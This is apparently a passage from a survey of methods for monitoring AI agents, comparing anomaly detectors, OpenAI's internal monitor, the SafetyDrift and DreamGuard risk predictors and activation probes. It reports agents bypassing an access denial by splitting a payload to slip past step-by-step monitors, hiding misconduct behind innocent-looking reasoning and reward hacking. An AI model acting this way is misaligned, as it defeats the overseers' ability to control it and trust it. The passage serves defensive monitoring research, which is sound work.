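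The first layer also limits what the whole system can catch. A wrongful refund that looks like 250 correct ones may never reach the layer that could check it against the policy. Google Cloud's overview gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so a customer would have to measure both with known failures.

Google analyses the sessions separately from the running agent, so the product adds no delay but can't stop a call. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview feature that Google added in November 2026, in which a judge model checks a proposed call against the operator's rules and can block it before it runs. The shop could use such a judge for refunds and the anomaly detector for unforeseen behaviour.

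The anomaly detector also requires the operator to record prompts and responses in full. An operator that keeps customers' details out of its monitoring data would have to change that policy before using the detector.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI began with the opposite design, in which a strong model read almost everything. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each conversation in full, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and their results. It finished within 30 minutes of the session's end and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system's coverage.

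Without a filter in front of it, the judge could catch failures that a surprise monitor would rate as ordinary. One agent, after receiving the message "Access is denied", tried several ways around the restriction. It obscured suspicious content and built a payload in small pieces so that no single step looked obviously wrong, and a monitor that scores one step at a time might have passed every piece.

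The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees tend to report what they can see. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how many failures the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. OpenAI also supplied the coverage figure itself. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test of that coverage and of whether agents could disable the monitoring. The test found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July.

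OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system began with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The LessWrong post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* describes the probes as classifiers that inspect the model's activity at every token it produces and escalate worrying signals.

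Whether the probes limit recall depends on how OpenAI connects them to the reviewer. If the reviewer read only what the probes escalated, no later layer could catch what the probes missed. If it still read nearly all traffic, as in March, the probes would add speed without reducing recall.

Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* links OpenAI's safety monitoring to 20% more computing during development. A developer may accept that for agents that can change the developer's own safeguards. A shop whose refund agent makes four calls would probably prefer to judge only the sessions in which money moves.

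An agent's written reasoning is useful to a monitor as long as it reflects what the agent is doing. If the refund agent writes "the customer sounds angry, so I'll ignore the 30-day limit", a judge can catch the breach before the payment. If the agent misreads the delivery date, its reasoning will look sound unless the judge also checks it against the order record. An agent can also misbehave while its reasoning looks innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A design that also scores tool calls and their results doesn't depend on the reasoning alone.

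### Predicting harm instead of surprise

Some newer monitors estimate how likely a session is to end in harm, so they can raise an alarm even when each step is ordinary. They need sessions with labelled outcomes to make this estimate.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a transition table, but its rows are levels of risk instead of tools. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules map these to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read sensitive data and then irreversibly sent something out over the network is at "violated" and can't leave that level.

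The researchers estimated the table from 285 sessions. From "mild", an agent stays at that level with a probability of 74%, moves to "elevated" with 13% and jumps straight to "violated" with 13%. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

> 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Repeating the calculation gives about 46% within five steps. The figure was 85% for research and communication tasks but below 5% for system administration and debugging, so Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate table for each of four task categories. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability for the current level and category passes a limit.

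They tested it on 72 further sessions, 38 of which ended in a violation:

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Model judge (Claude Haiku), current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Model judge with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.01 ms |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, but the task category alone may explain nearly all of this result. Across all 357 sessions, violations occurred in all 100 communication sessions, 80 of 100 data-handling sessions and only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling session at the start would have caught 180 of the 186 sessions with violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe sessions (12%). The test doesn't show that tracking the agent's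 risk level improves on this rule.

The labels also favour SafetyDrift over the judges. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and they took into account that an agent had sent an email but not what the email said. A judge that correctly approved a harmless summary could therefore be scored as giving a false negative. The same rules would record a violation whenever the refund agent looks up an order and emails the customer, if customer records count as sensitive.

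*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handwritten risk levels with a learned state. A GRU summarises the session so far and predicts how the agent's next action would change that summary. The researchers first train it on recorded sessions to predict what the agent will observe next, then on steps labelled as hazardous. Steps leading up to a hazard get a weaker label, which fades the further they are from the hazard.

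Before each call, DreamGuard estimates the risk that this action does harm immediately (a) and the risk that the session is building towards harm. It smooths the second estimate in two ways, as a running average that keeps older evidence (b) and as an average over recent steps (c). Leaving out the weights, it combines them as

> S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Suppose a call's immediate risk, a, is only 0.1, but the other two estimates are 0.4 and 0.5. The combined risk, S, is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73. DreamGuard blocks the call if a exceeds one limit, holds it if S exceeds another, and otherwise lets it run. Lin and colleagues set both limits from safe sessions, much as operators set a surprise threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept.

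In tests, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the sessions where risk built up over many steps, and took 25 milliseconds per call. The 96.3% figure means little without a false-alarm rate, so the live test is more informative. In that test, DreamGuard had the best balance of safety and task utility among the monitors that Lin and colleagues compared. Its task utility was 90.4%, but only 72.9% of outcomes were safe.

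The shop's main obstacle is getting enough labeled sessions. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that about 200 sessions were enough for a stable table, but half of theirs ended in a violation. If only 0.1% of sessions fail, staff would have to audit about 100,000 random sessions to find 100 failures. The shop could instead stage failures in a test copy of its systems, but the monitor would then learn only from failures the engineers had thought of.

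### Probes that read a tool decision before the call

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a particular behaviour from a model's activations. The activation distance tested on SILENT-Bench needed only successful sessions as examples.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built two probes that read the model just before it acts. One estimates whether the task needs a tool at this point, and the other estimates whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk. They trained the probes on recorded tool-use sessions and tested them with the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

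Tatsat and Shater first averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the averaged activations down into features, only a few of which are active at any time. Probes on the raw activations predicted better than probes on the features, but they kept the features because a person can inspect which ones caused a warning, which matters to an auditor at a bank. They also set the most important features to zero, which shows how much the probe relied on them but not whether they cause the agent to call a tool.

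The first probe could help with silent failures, such as an agent reporting a tool's result without calling the tool. If the probe indicates that the task needs a tool and the agent is about to answer without one, the operator can pause the session. The probe would not catch the refund agent's false promise, because the agent makes it through `send_email`, which is itself a tool call. For that, the shop would need a probe for each tool.

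The risk probe was less stable than the first probe. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign the risk levels, with read-only lookups at the lowest level and logins, outgoing messages and dangerous commands at the highest. Once the agent has written its call, an ordinary program could look up the same level with less computation and block the call before it runs. *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* argues more generally that a readable signal inside a model doesn't prove a safety benefit over simpler monitoring of behaviour.

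Probes have a clearer advantage when the call itself looks normal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking (gaming a test or reward instead of doing the task) is accompanied by a clear internal signal, and describes probes that detect it in real time. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread until a baseline fitted on the whole group would have treated it as normal. A probe for cheating could still raise an alarm, because its score depends on each agent's own activations and not on how many other agents cheat.
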